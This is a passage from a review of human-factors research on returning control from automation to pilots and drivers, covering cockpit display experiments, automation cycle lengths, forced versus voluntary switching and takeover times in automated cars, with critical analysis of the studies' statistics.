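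The error rates fit this explanation. People got 95 percent of confirmations right but only 78 percent of classifications. They did worst when they had to notice whether a number, such as a fighter's bearing, was changing. Ballas and colleagues also cite an earlier cockpit experiment in which a checklist of emergency procedures improved performance but a diagram of the controls needed did not.

The touchscreen had its own drawback. In the first moments after resuming the contacts, people who used it followed the aircraft in the gunsight less accurately than people who used the keypad, even though the computer had never taken over that tracking task. Ballas and colleagues suggest that reaching for the screen is itself a form of tracking and competed with the joystick. A pilot aiming at an enemy aircraft might well prefer to handle the contacts a second later than to track less accurately.

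### Seeing the handback coming

Participants also filled in 24 rating scales, five of which gave significant results. Users of the graphical display felt better able to foresee the switches between automatic and manual control, and more aware of the tactical situation when the automation ended. In later interviews, they said they had noticed activity pick up just before the computer returned the contacts. Users of the table had not noticed this, although the same number of contacts had appeared at the same times.

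People's ratings of their own awareness are usually poor evidence, but these come with a correct, though fairly general, observation about the task. Participants could describe how many contacts had appeared while the computer was in charge but could not give details. The warning sign was also a product of the experimental scenarios, and an autopilot that fails because of a broken sensor may give no warning.

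Ballas and colleagues suggest that foresight may have helped users of the graphical touchscreen resume quickly. Foresight was not enough by itself, since people with the graphical display and a keypad saw the same build-up and still had a deficit of more than a second. Each display also stayed on both during and after automation, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of watching the contacts while the computer handled them from the benefit of having a clearer screen afterwards. Blanking the screen for half of the participants during the automated periods would have separated the two.

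### How much twelve or twenty people can show

The interface accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in the deficit among the twelve people tested twice (F(3, 8) = 11.9). This is a very large effect, but probably an overestimate, because an experiment this small reaches significance only when the difference in its sample is large. The four interfaces averaged three people each, so one unusually quick learner could noticeably change a group's result.

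Using each person's own later speed as the baseline removes differences in people's general speed. The test covers all four interfaces at once, so it supports the claim that they differ but not a ranking of every pair. It is reasonable to conclude that the display and controls can change the time people need to resume this task by about a second. The finding about confirmations and classifications is more tentative because Ballas and colleagues explained it only after seeing it.

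### A backlog on the screen

Kieras and David Meyer later modelled the experiment in EPIC, a computer simulation of how people see, decide and move. In the model, the deficit arises because the operator has to catch up on a display it has not been monitoring. When the buzzer sounds, the simulated operator must search among several contacts and may look at the wrong one first. The delay should therefore grow with the number of contacts waiting.

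Ballas's group tested this with a scenario in which only one contact needed attention, some time after the buzzer. The deficit disappeared, and people dealt with that contact as quickly as with later ones. The modellers had used the model to predict this result before they looked at the data, so it is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. The model also fits the absence of a detectable deficit in Stasch and Mack's experiment, where there was almost no backlog. But its assumption that people ignored the display during automation is too simple, because some users of the graphical display had noticed the contacts building up.

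If searching the screen causes the delay, a signal that points to the right contact should remove most of it. Ballas's group played sounds through headphones, such as a siren for a fighter, that seemed to come from the contact that had waited longest. Kieras's simulation predicted that people who used the sound to choose a contact would have a much smaller deficit but be no faster later on. Instead, people were slightly faster throughout. Kieras could reproduce that pattern by assuming that the sound drew the eyes automatically. Because of long delays, the laboratory had not collected a complete set of data, so the test was less thorough than Kieras had planned.

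In *The Design of Mixed-Use, Virtual Auditory Displays*, Brock, Ballas and colleagues (2004) tested similar sounds with 18 people whose two screens were about 90 degrees apart. With sounds that matched the contacts' positions, participants tracked more accurately and made 5,680 head movements in total, versus 7,402 without any sounds. A separate alarm for poor tracking did not improve tracking and may have made it worse. Participants judged the contacts themselves throughout, so the experiment did not include a handback.

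Like the 1992 experiment, these later studies show that the display matters, but they don't show that handback is faster because people were kept informed during automation. They also give designers little basis for predicting which display will work. Kieras, Meyer and Ballas (2001) observe in *Towards demystification of direct manipulation* that intuition is a poor guide to how well people will perform with these interfaces, because so many psychological mechanisms interact.

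The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, was similarly cautious in a 2020 review. It called interface design a key consideration in adaptive automation and reported some evidence that such automation helps operators recognise and recover from failures, but it found the research limited and detailed design guidance scarce. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), a US Army report from USAARL, covers how displays that explain the automation, and the way control is transferred, affect workload, awareness and trust.

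## Pilots switched between manual and automatic control: how often and how abruptly

A delay of about a second, like the one Ballas and colleagues found, matters little if a pilot takes a task back once an hour, but it could matter a great deal if that happens every half minute. Long stretches of automation also cause problems, because people stop watching the task. A designer therefore has to choose a cycle length, the time a task stays automated or manual before it switches. Switches can be forced, meaning the system changes who has control, or voluntary, meaning the person requests or accepts the change.

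In the early 1990s the US Navy funded a series of experiments on these choices. Their results seem to conflict on whether short cycles do harm, partly because the researchers called anything from 15 seconds to ten minutes "short" and measured performance over very different lengths of time after the switch.

### Ten minutes automated, ten minutes by hand

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1991), Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues tested 24 young adults, none of them pilots, on a flight simulation with three tasks. The participants used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol near the centre of a window, watched four engine gauges for faults, and turned pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons. After five minutes of practice, they completed four half-hour sessions over two days. In each session they did all three tasks manually for ten minutes, left one to the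 computer for the next ten, and then did all three manually again.

Three six-person groups each had a different task automated. A fourth group never had automation and spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time task. People with automation still had to supervise it and count small irregularities in its work. They reported about 40 percent of these, so they were paying it some attention.

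Automating one task helped people perform the other two. Tracking error fell by about 16 percent and response time to engine faults by about 19 percent, although the benefits were reliable only in the first half hour. When people resumed manual control of the automated task, performance did not get significantly worse on any measure.

| Measure | Ten manual minutes before automation | Ten manual minutes after automation |
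|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Response time to engine faults | 3.79 s | 3.47 s |
| Engine faults detected | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Fuel error | 464 | 443 |

Practice may have hidden a loss in performance when people returned to manual control, because the return always came after the first manual period and people were still improving at all three tasks. A comparison with the group without automation might have revealed such a loss by showing how much improvement to expect from practice alone. Parasuraman and colleagues had planned to make that comparison only if they found a loss in the other groups, and they found none, so they did not make it.

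The averages in the table also cover all 24 people, though each task had been automated for only six of them. If a handback harmed only the task that came back, the average would show a quarter of the harm. The experimenters also plotted the groups separately and saw no consistent loss, but with six people in each group they could have missed a modest one.

### How the measuring window decides the answer

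Each figure in the table is an average over ten minutes. Suppose someone tracks 20 percent worse than usual for the first 15 seconds after a handback and then tracks normally. Fifteen seconds is 2.5 percent of ten minutes, so the average gets worse by only 0.5 percent (20 percent of 2.5 percent). More generally, if performance is worse by a fraction *d* for *t* seconds, the apparent loss in an average over *T* seconds is *d* × *t*/*T*.

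| Period averaged after the handback | Apparent loss from 15 seconds at 20 percent worse |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 20% |
| 30 seconds | 10% |
| 1 minute | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.5% |

In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, average tracking error differed by 5.6 percent between the two manual periods, a difference that was not statistically significant. A 15-second disturbance would have to more than triple the tracking error while it lasted to change a ten-minute average by that much. The experiment therefore makes a serious loss of tracking accuracy lasting several minutes unlikely, but provides almost no evidence about the first 15 seconds.

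The formula suits tracking best, because the experimenters calculated an error for each second and then averaged those errors. Their fault-detection measure was even less sensitive to a brief loss. Each ten-minute period contained only four engine faults, at least 90 seconds apart, so at most one could occur in the first 15 seconds. The fuel-control measure was more sensitive, since the tanks drained at 800 gallons a minute. Someone who left the pumps off for 15 seconds would be 200 gallons short until they noticed and made up the difference.

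Ballas and colleagues avoided the problem with long averages by comparing the first decision after the handback with the seventh. A ten-minute average can still be the right measure for estimating how much fuel a flight will use or how long it will take, but not for judging how a pilot will perform after getting control back ten seconds before landing.

Cycle length might matter even if every handback disrupts tracking equally, because the disruption takes up a larger share of a shorter manual period. If tracking is 20 percent worse for the first 15 seconds after a handback, the average loss is 0.5 percent over a ten-minute manual period, 5 percent over a one-minute period, and 20 percent over a 15-second period. The deficit should therefore be easier to detect when cycles are very short.

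### Cycles of less than a minute

In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) tested six pilots with an average of about 3,700 flying hours. The pilots sat in a stationary cockpit and always managed the fuel and watched the gauges themselves, while a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each pilot flew nine five-minute trials, one for each combination of the three cycle lengths and three levels of tracking difficulty. The display changed to show whether the pilot or the automation had control. One time in ten, the automation failed and returned the tracking early, which gave the pilots a reason to keep watching it.

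The pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, and significantly better than with the 60-second cycle. If each handback had disrupted tracking for many seconds, they should have tracked worst with the shortest cycle. Cycle length had no detectable effect on the other two tasks.

The pilots rated time pressure and mental effort highest at 15 seconds. Scallen and colleagues conclude that the pilots tracked better only by working harder. That is plausible, but the rating differences they call significant in their discussion narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08).

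A larger problem with the design is that each period of manual tracking lasted as long as the automated period before it, whether that was 15 or 60 seconds. The worse tracking in the long cycle could therefore come from the longer time away from manual control or from the longer spell of manual work.

A second analysis suggests that the additional error in the 60-second cycle came from the longer spell of manual work. It covered only the first 15 seconds after each automated period, when cycle length made no difference to tracking (F < 1). With the shortest cycle, those 15 seconds were the entire manual period. The additional error must therefore have built up later in the minute, when a pilot recovering from a handback should have been improving. Scallen and colleagues also infer that pilots' tracking deteriorated as each manual period went on. There may be a simpler explanation. If the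 automation left the cursor close to its target, pilots began each manual period with little error, and they did so most often with the shortest cycle.

The abstract nevertheless states that the results support the view that "excessively short cycles of automation prove disruptive to performance". The tracking data do not fit this well, and the discussion calls the advantage of the shortest cycle counter-intuitive. The pilots' later comments support the warning better. The five of six pilots who completed the questionnaire described the switching as moderately distracting. Three of them said they could not track at their best immediately after a period of automation, although two of these three thought they recovered fairly quickly. In an earlier, preliminary study, pilots had complained that very short cycles made it especially hard to regain control.

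The pilots' reports and the tracking data may both be accurate. A pilot would probably notice two seconds of clumsy tracking, but if tracking were 20 percent worse for that long, the average over 15 seconds would change by less than 3 percent. A change that small could easily go undetected with six pilots. Because no pilot tracked by hand for a whole trial, equal tracking after 15 and 60 seconds of automation could mean that neither caused a deficit, or that both caused the same one.

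In the first 15 seconds, pilots controlled the fuel less well when the tracking was harder (p = 0.059), a pattern that did not appear in the averages for whole trials. They may have neglected the fuel while they regained control of the tracking. Similarly, the touchscreen users in the experiment by Ballas and colleagues aimed less accurately while they caught up on the contacts. Scallen and colleagues suggest automating the fuel task during these moments. That might help, but the pilot would then have to take back another task a few seconds later.

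Some evidence also suggests that frequent switching harms performance. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of seven papers from the Navy's research, includes one by Hilburn and colleagues on a similar set of three tasks. In some sessions, participants could have the computer do the tracking for two minutes whenever they liked. They switched three to ten times in a 20-minute session, and performance on all three measures fell as the number of switches rose.

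Hilburn and colleagues present this analysis as preliminary. People who were struggling may have asked for help more often, in which case poor performance caused the switching. Because every automated period lasted two minutes, people who switched more often also did less tracking themselves.

According to one of the 13 design guidelines in the same volume, relatively short cycles do not harm manual skills. The guideline is based on ten-minute cycles, which are five times as long as the automated periods that Hilburn and colleagues used and 40 times as long as the shortest ones in the cockpit experiment. A designer who read only the guideline could easily apply it to a system that switches every few seconds.

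### Oscillation and the minimum interval

Pilots in these experiments switched at fixed times or when they chose to. A working adaptive system would need a trigger, such as an estimate of the pilot's workload, and the trigger could make control flip back and forth. In the cycle Scallen and colleagues describe, the system takes over a task because the pilot is overloaded, and soon returns it because the situation has settled down. Regaining manual control takes effort, so the estimate of workload rises again and the system takes the task back.

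Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system takes a task away when workload exceeds 70 and returns it when workload falls below 40. The pilot's other duties amount to 35, so the system returns the task. The task adds 25, and the pilot could manage the total of 60 indefinitely. But catching up on the task adds another 15 for a few seconds, which raises workload to 75, and the system takes the task away again. Workload drops back to 35, the system returns the task, and the cycle repeats. The pilot keeps having to catch up and never gets to the steady workload of 60.

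The paper's remedy is to make the system wait a minimum time after a task changes hands before switching it again. In the example, a minimum slightly longer than the catching-up period is enough, because workload will have fallen to 60 by the time the system can act. If the task added 40 instead of 25, the pilot would be overloaded even after catching up, and the minimum would slow the oscillation without stopping it. The designer would then have to leave the task automated until the pilot's other duties became lighter.

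Scallen and colleagues do not give a figure for the minimum, and it would be hard to choose one. They cite reports from the Gulf War that pilots often spent less than 30 seconds over a target, during which they handed off other tasks to concentrate on the weapons. If a pilot had taken a task back shortly before reaching the target, a one-minute minimum would stop the system from helping with it at the most important moment. An exception for emergencies would solve this, if the system could recognise one.

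The proposal also applies to each task separately, so a pilot with four tasks and a one-minute minimum between switches of each could still face a switch every 15 seconds on average. It is unknown whether that is as disruptive as switching one task every 15 seconds. The paper leaves open, for later experiments, whether a limit should cover all of a pilot's tasks together.

### Who makes the switch

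Hilburn and colleagues also compared voluntary and forced switches. In two of the four sessions, each participant decided when to automate the tracking. In the other two, the computer switched at the times another participant had chosen, so both kinds of session had, on average, the same number of switches at the same times. A warning appeared on the screen before each forced switch, which made these switches less abrupt than an autopilot disconnecting without notice.

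Participants performed slightly worse with adaptive automation under both arrangements, but the decline was smaller when they decided for themselves when to switch. Having a choice may have helped, or they may have benefited from switching at moments that suited them rather than at times copied from somebody else.

A recent USAARL study tested 24 rated Army aviators on four tasks: tracking, fuel management, watching warning lights and answering radio calls. A model estimated workload from the combination of tasks under way at each moment. The system selected a task to automate when the estimate rose above an upper limit, and one to return to the aviator when the estimate fell below a lower limit. Because the model did not measure the aviators themselves, the effort of catching up after a handback could not make the system switch tasks back and forth, but the system also could not detect when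 an aviator was struggling after a handback.

The experiment included switches from manual to automatic control and back. In the voluntary condition, a task's switch turned red to suggest automating the task and green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the forced condition, the system made both kinds of change, and the aviator could neither refuse nor request one. USAARL does not report results separately for the two directions, so the effect of a forced handback could be larger or smaller than the overall effect of forced switching.

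The aviators flew four ten-minute blocks, one for each combination of the two kinds of switch and two displays. The plain display had only the switches, while the explanatory display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits at which the system would act. The experimenters tested awareness with freeze questions, scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Plain display, forced | Plain display, voluntary | Explanatory display, forced | Explanatory display, voluntary |
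|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary switches. The kind of switch had a large effect on ten measures of awareness combined (η² = .58, where η² is the proportion of variation associated with the factor) and a slightly larger effect on comprehension alone (.63). But perception was worse with voluntary switches. Pilots who controlled the switching gave fewer correct answers to questions about the current state of the display, and this difference was also significant. They may have used some of their attention to consider the suggestions.

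Part of the gain in comprehension may come from the choice of questions. One example in the report asks which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Someone who pressed the switches can remember the answer without understanding the flight any better. Knowing what the machine has been doing is useful at a handback, but the person needs to know other things too.

USAARL also concludes that the explanatory display raised workload (η² = .35) and recommends plain displays for demanding phases of flight. Its table of means does not support this. The strongest individual effect was on a multitasking score, which was higher with the explanatory display (0.76 and 0.83) than with the plain one (0.62 and 0.64). The aviators' own ratings of workload hardly differed. USAARL also reports better projection with the plain display, but the means in the table favour the explanatory one. Either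 the text or the table has the direction wrong, and until someone corrects it, the study doesn't justify removing explanations from a cockpit.

The aviators also looked at automated tasks less when they had chosen to automate them. They spent 12 to 14 percent of their time looking at the fuel task with voluntary switches and 18 to 33 percent with forced ones. USAARL interprets this as better-founded trust. But the experimenters had set the automation to perform only slightly better than a novice, so it needed some monitoring. People who trust their own decision to delegate may lose track of the task more easily than people who resent having lost control.

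Voluntary switching also depends on people asking for help when they need it. In another of the papers that Morrison collected, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let participants automate a tracking task during a 100-minute session. Fuel errors rose from 522 gallons in the first period when automation was available to 1,178 gallons in the second. Average use of the automation fell from 280 to 168 seconds, but this drop was not significant because participants varied so much. In the second period, the participants with the largest fuel errors seldom used the automation. The researchers suggest that a system should start the automation itself when a pilot is tired.

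These results are compatible with letting the pilot decide in ordinary conditions and having the system take over when the pilot can't cope. They provide less guidance on how to return control to the pilot. A system that has taken over a task from an exhausted pilot can keep doing it until the pilot agrees to take it back, but this isn't possible if the system has failed.

### Short manual periods between long automated ones

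The Navy's researchers also tested a version of Bainbridge's proposal for a short manual period in every shift. The computer monitored the engine gauges but missed some faults, which people had to catch. As in the earlier work on complacency, people caught fewer faults with the computer monitoring than when they monitored the gauges by hand. Even experienced pilots caught about 55 percent of faults with the computer, compared with about 70 percent by hand.

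Eighteen non-pilots then worked through nine ten-minute blocks. One group had automated monitoring throughout. A second group monitored the gauges by hand in the fifth block and then returned to automation. In a third group, only participants whose detection rate had been too low made the same switch. In the first four blocks, all three groups detected about 35 percent of the faults that the automation missed. In the sixth block, the two groups with manual practice detected about 60 percent, twice as many as the group without it. Pilots in a similar test also improved after a manual block.

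The benefit faded over the following blocks. In a further experiment with 12 blocks, participants did the monitoring task manually in the fifth and eighth, and each time they got better again at detecting faults the automation missed. The researchers infer that designers could decide how often to schedule manual periods by setting how far detection may fall between them. Two manual periods in two hours are too few to show that the benefit would last through a working week, when people might come to treat them as routine interruptions.

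It is also unclear why the manual period helped. It may have restored people's feel for the gauges or reminded them how often faults occur. It may also have refreshed them as a rest break would, since the comparison group had no interruption in the fifth block. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group a break and showing another group a recording of the faults.

These experiments only partly support Bainbridge's proposal. They measured whether people noticed that the automation had missed a fault, and the correct response was a single key press. In an emergency, a pilot may also have to diagnose an unfamiliar problem while controlling the aircraft. Better detection would give the pilot more time, but the experiments did not test whether ten minutes of routine manual work makes anyone better at those tasks.

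## Drivers taking over from automated cars

Pilots in the Navy's experiments could expect a task back within minutes, but a driver whose car steers itself along a motorway may go an hour before having to take over, and may be holding a phone when it happens. The car keeps moving while the driver catches up. Researchers have timed this handback in well over a hundred experiments, most in driving simulators.

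The standards body SAE International sorts automated cars into levels by what the driver must still do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in unprompted. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, usually a tone and a warning symbol.

### One takeover, stage by stage

No single experiment has timed a whole takeover, so the sequence below combines several. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (*What determines the take-over time?*, 2015) measured the first two seconds. Their 89 drivers, in a Daimler simulator, used a console knob to write texts or search the internet on the car's central display until the takeover request came. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, 2013) recorded the first braking and steering by people doing a demanding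 visual task in a BMW simulator. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (*Transition to manual*, 2014) followed drivers in the University of Leeds simulator for a minute after the automation switched off. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research on how long a visually distracted driver needs to regain situation awareness.

| Stage | Time after the request or switch-off | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.69 s | Zeeb and colleagues |
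| First hand on the wheel | 1.14 s | Zeeb and colleagues |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s with a 5 s time budget, 3.10 s with 7 s | Gold and colleagues |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s with a 5 s time budget, 3.65 s with 7 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Situation awareness regained | About 7 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Active steering resumed | 10–15 s | Merat and colleagues |
| Steering settled | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

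The takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, so it covers only the first few seconds of this sequence. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the driver turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Many later experiments adopted these thresholds, but others counted any touch of the wheel or pedals, which shortens the takeover times they report.

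### What lengthens or shortens the takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, people had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds.

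Comparing two conditions within the same experiment gives the clearest evidence about causes. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. Its baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible request, a visual side task, free hands and no other traffic to consider.

| Condition | Average difference within experiments | Model estimate (baseline 2.15 s) |
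|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | 2.75 s at medium urgency, 3.43 s at low urgency |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 2.71 s |
| Visual side task, hands free | +0.29 s | 1.95 s without the task |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |
| Audible request, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s | 2.66 s without sound |
| Vibrating request, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s | 1.80 s with vibration added |
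| Other traffic | +0.49 s | 2.58 s |

The within-experiment figures for traffic and for the two forms of request each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

The model predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device adds 0.231 to the logarithm, which multiplies the time by e^0.231, or about 1.26. Low urgency multiplies the time by about 1.59 compared with high urgency. For a driver holding a phone at low urgency, the model predicts 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59, or about 4.3 seconds.

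Takeover time depends more on whether drivers are holding something than on whether they are moving their hands. It averaged 2.72 seconds in experiments with a side task that required hand movements, such as tapping a screen, and 2.74 seconds in those without one. With a handheld device the average was 3.61 seconds, compared with 2.54 without. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind.

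Researchers disagree about which part of a takeover determines how long it takes. Zeeb and colleagues argue that it is thinking and that movement matters little. Zhang and colleagues cite a later experiment, also led by Zhang, in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request. The disagreement probably comes from differences in the side tasks. The drivers in the Daimler simulator only had to let go of a knob, so movement could hardly have delayed them, whereas a driver with a tablet on their lap has to put it down first.

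Practice makes the published average takeover times shorter than a driver's first real takeover would be. People were about a second faster on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people in more than one condition. The drivers in the Daimler simulator had practised two easy takeovers before the experimenters timed a hard one. An owner whose car rarely hands back control doesn't get this practice, and Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators.

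Drivers respond faster to a tone or vibration than to a light alone, presumably because a driver looking at a screen can miss a light. Takeover requests that also indicate where the hazard is do not make drivers respond any faster. They might help drivers choose the right response, which takeover time does not measure.

*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) reports an average difference of only 0.1 seconds between older and younger drivers' takeover times, although simple reactions slow with age. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by getting less absorbed in the side task, or by taking over promptly even when they don't need to.

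### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a short takeover time may mean only that the danger was close, not that the driver was ready. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing, as research on braking does, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers under no time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under time pressure.

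Gold and colleagues examined what drivers do when they have little time to take over. Their participants travelled at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway, behind a car that hid an accident. The car ahead suddenly changed lanes, and the takeover request sounded either five or seven seconds before the collision point. The middle lane was empty, so the best response was to move into it smoothly.

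*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), gives the mean takeover times in this experiment as 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. Drivers thus spent about 0.8 of the two extra seconds deciding and kept about 1.2 for the manoeuvre. Three of the 15 drivers given five seconds came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and those who didn't could have hit a car in their blind spot.

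The experiment also had 13 people who drove manually throughout and met the same accident without a warning tone.

| Time budget | Mean peak acceleration after automation | Mean peak acceleration of manual drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.81 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² |
| 7 s | 5.67 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

High acceleration from braking or swerving brings the tyres closer to losing their grip. Drivers who had just taken over from automation with seven seconds to react still handled the car more violently than manual drivers with five seconds. Both differences between automated and manual driving were statistically significant, although only five manual drivers remained in the five-second group.

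Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with less time to take over react faster but generally worse. The evidence that they react worse is weaker. Acceleration did not differ significantly between the five-second and seven-second conditions, so that claim depends mostly on the drivers' unnecessary stops, heavier braking and fewer glances in the mirrors, all from a sample of 28 people.

### The slow drivers behind the average

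The distribution of takeover times has a long tail of slow responses, so a seven-second time budget can be too short for some drivers even if the average is three seconds. Suppose that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with a mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 2 percent of drivers would then take more than seven seconds. These figures are invented, but a carmaker with thousands of takeovers a day could not ignore that rate of late responses.

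Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more widely spread times (r = 0.82), so an average gives some information about the slowest responses, but little about the extreme cases that cause crashes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Some experiments also left out people who never responded, which makes their averages too short. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to derive a safe time budget from their data.

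The slowest takeovers occur when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 drivers resume control in situations such as a planned motorway exit, after reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. Claims Journal (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some of the slower drivers may have finished reading a paragraph first, but a car that switched off its automation ten seconds after the takeover request would still have caught them unprepared.

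The Daimler simulator experiment shows that drivers who crash are not necessarily slow at every stage. Zeeb and colleagues sorted drivers by where they looked during the last minute of automated driving. The 20 drivers they called high-risk looked at the road for about 1 percent of that minute, and their longest spell without looking at it averaged 44 seconds. The 33 low-risk drivers looked at the road for 13 percent of the minute, and their longest spell without looking at it was about nine seconds.

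A broken-down vehicle then appeared in their lane while other cars blocked the lane to the left, so braking was the only safe response. All groups looked up and took hold of the wheel equally quickly. The high-risk drivers started braking after 2.31 seconds and the low-risk drivers after 1.63 seconds. Of the high-risk drivers, 45 percent crashed, compared with 15 percent of the low-risk drivers.

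All but two of the drivers who crashed hit a car in the left-hand lane, not the vehicle in front of them. Their main mistake was steering into traffic they had not noticed or had misjudged. If they had braked two-thirds of a second sooner, they might not have had to decide whether to swerve, but drivers who had been glancing at the road were also more likely to know that the left-hand lane was full.

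The drivers chose how often to look up, so careful people may have crashed less for other reasons. The difference in crashes across all three groups also just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the experimenters had deliberately made the emergency hard. The evidence for a difference in braking is stronger. It suggests that a car could use a camera to estimate how well a driver would respond to a takeover request, and make the request sooner if the driver had not looked up for a while.

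### Forty seconds of unsteady steering

Merat and colleagues studied how drivers take back control when there is no emergency. The car drove itself along a gently curving motorway at 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Either way, the driver had to steer for a minute before the automation came back on.

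For the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, the car wandered little within its lane and drivers made few steering corrections. Between 10 and 15 seconds, the wandering and the corrections both increased sharply. They settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time the car had travelled more than a kilometre. When the automation had switched off because drivers had looked away for a long time, their gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

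Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds of little steering as a lag before drivers really resumed control. The car may also have needed little steering at first because the automation had left it centred and pointing straight ahead. Similarly, the tracking cursor in the cockpit experiment by Scallen and colleagues may have started each manual period close to its target. The car's starting position is a weaker explanation for the burst of corrections that followed, when drivers seem to have noticed that the car had drifted and corrected too much.

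The 40-second figure, which people often quote as the time a driver needs, comes from a small sample. The paper reports on 37 drivers, but the degrees of freedom in its analyses over time imply that only 20 to 26 had complete data. The figure is also an average for uneventful motorway driving. The experiment did not test how well drivers would manage if they had to avoid an obstacle after five seconds, before their steering had settled.

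Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they can predict the handback, but their data only partly support this. The amount of wandering did not differ significantly between the two drives. Drivers made more steering corrections after the predictable handbacks, which Merat and colleagues take as a sign of firmer control, although they note that researchers normally associate such corrections with a demanding drive. The unpredictable handbacks also always came just after the driver had looked away for ten seconds, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of surprise and distraction. Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that prediction helps, as drivers took over about half a second sooner when the schedule or the traffic had led them to expect the request.

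### Building a picture of the traffic

A driver who takes over needs to steer steadily to stay in the lane and also needs to know what the other cars are doing. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs about seven seconds to understand the surrounding traffic. That is more than twice the average takeover time, so a typical driver acts well before fully understanding the traffic.

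In *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time*, Vlakveld and colleagues at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, measured what drivers miss in the meantime. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Half were asked to take over four seconds before they had to resume driving, and the other half six seconds before. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked at latent hazards, which are places from which a danger could emerge. Drivers with four seconds looked at 29 percent of these hazards, and drivers with six seconds looked at 47 percent.

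So two more seconds made a large difference, but drivers still missed more than half of the hazards. The study had no group that drove manually, so it is unclear how many they would have missed anyway, since even attentive drivers overlook some. A driver can also look at a lorry without working out that it may pull over, just as some of the students with the life-support system checked a reading without taking it in.

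Latent hazards are a good test of a takeover because they require projection, the third level of situation awareness, in which drivers predict what will happen next. Reacting to a stationary car ahead requires little more than perception, so an experiment that presents only a stationary car can make drivers look fully recovered when they would have missed a child about to step out from behind it.

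### How long the warning should be

Researchers commonly give distracted drivers a time budget of seven seconds to take over, a figure that goes back to Gold and colleagues. In that study, drivers given seven seconds still braked and swerved harder than people who had been driving all along. Liang and colleagues doubt that seven seconds is enough, citing evidence that drivers have low situation awareness with this budget and that it may not meet most drivers' needs in real takeovers.

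Liang and colleagues list 11 studies whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations vary partly because the studies had different aims. One study looked for the shortest time that was safe and efficient and settled on 10 seconds. In another study, not among the 11, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15 because it felt more comfortable.

Another reason is the range of time budgets the studies tested. Eight of the 11 recommend the longest budget they tried, or a longer one. A study that finds seven seconds better than four has not shown that seven is enough, because ten might be better still. These recommendations are best read as lower limits.

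Liang and colleagues propose thinking about the budget in two parts, the takeover time and a takeover buffer, which is whatever remains for the manoeuvre:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

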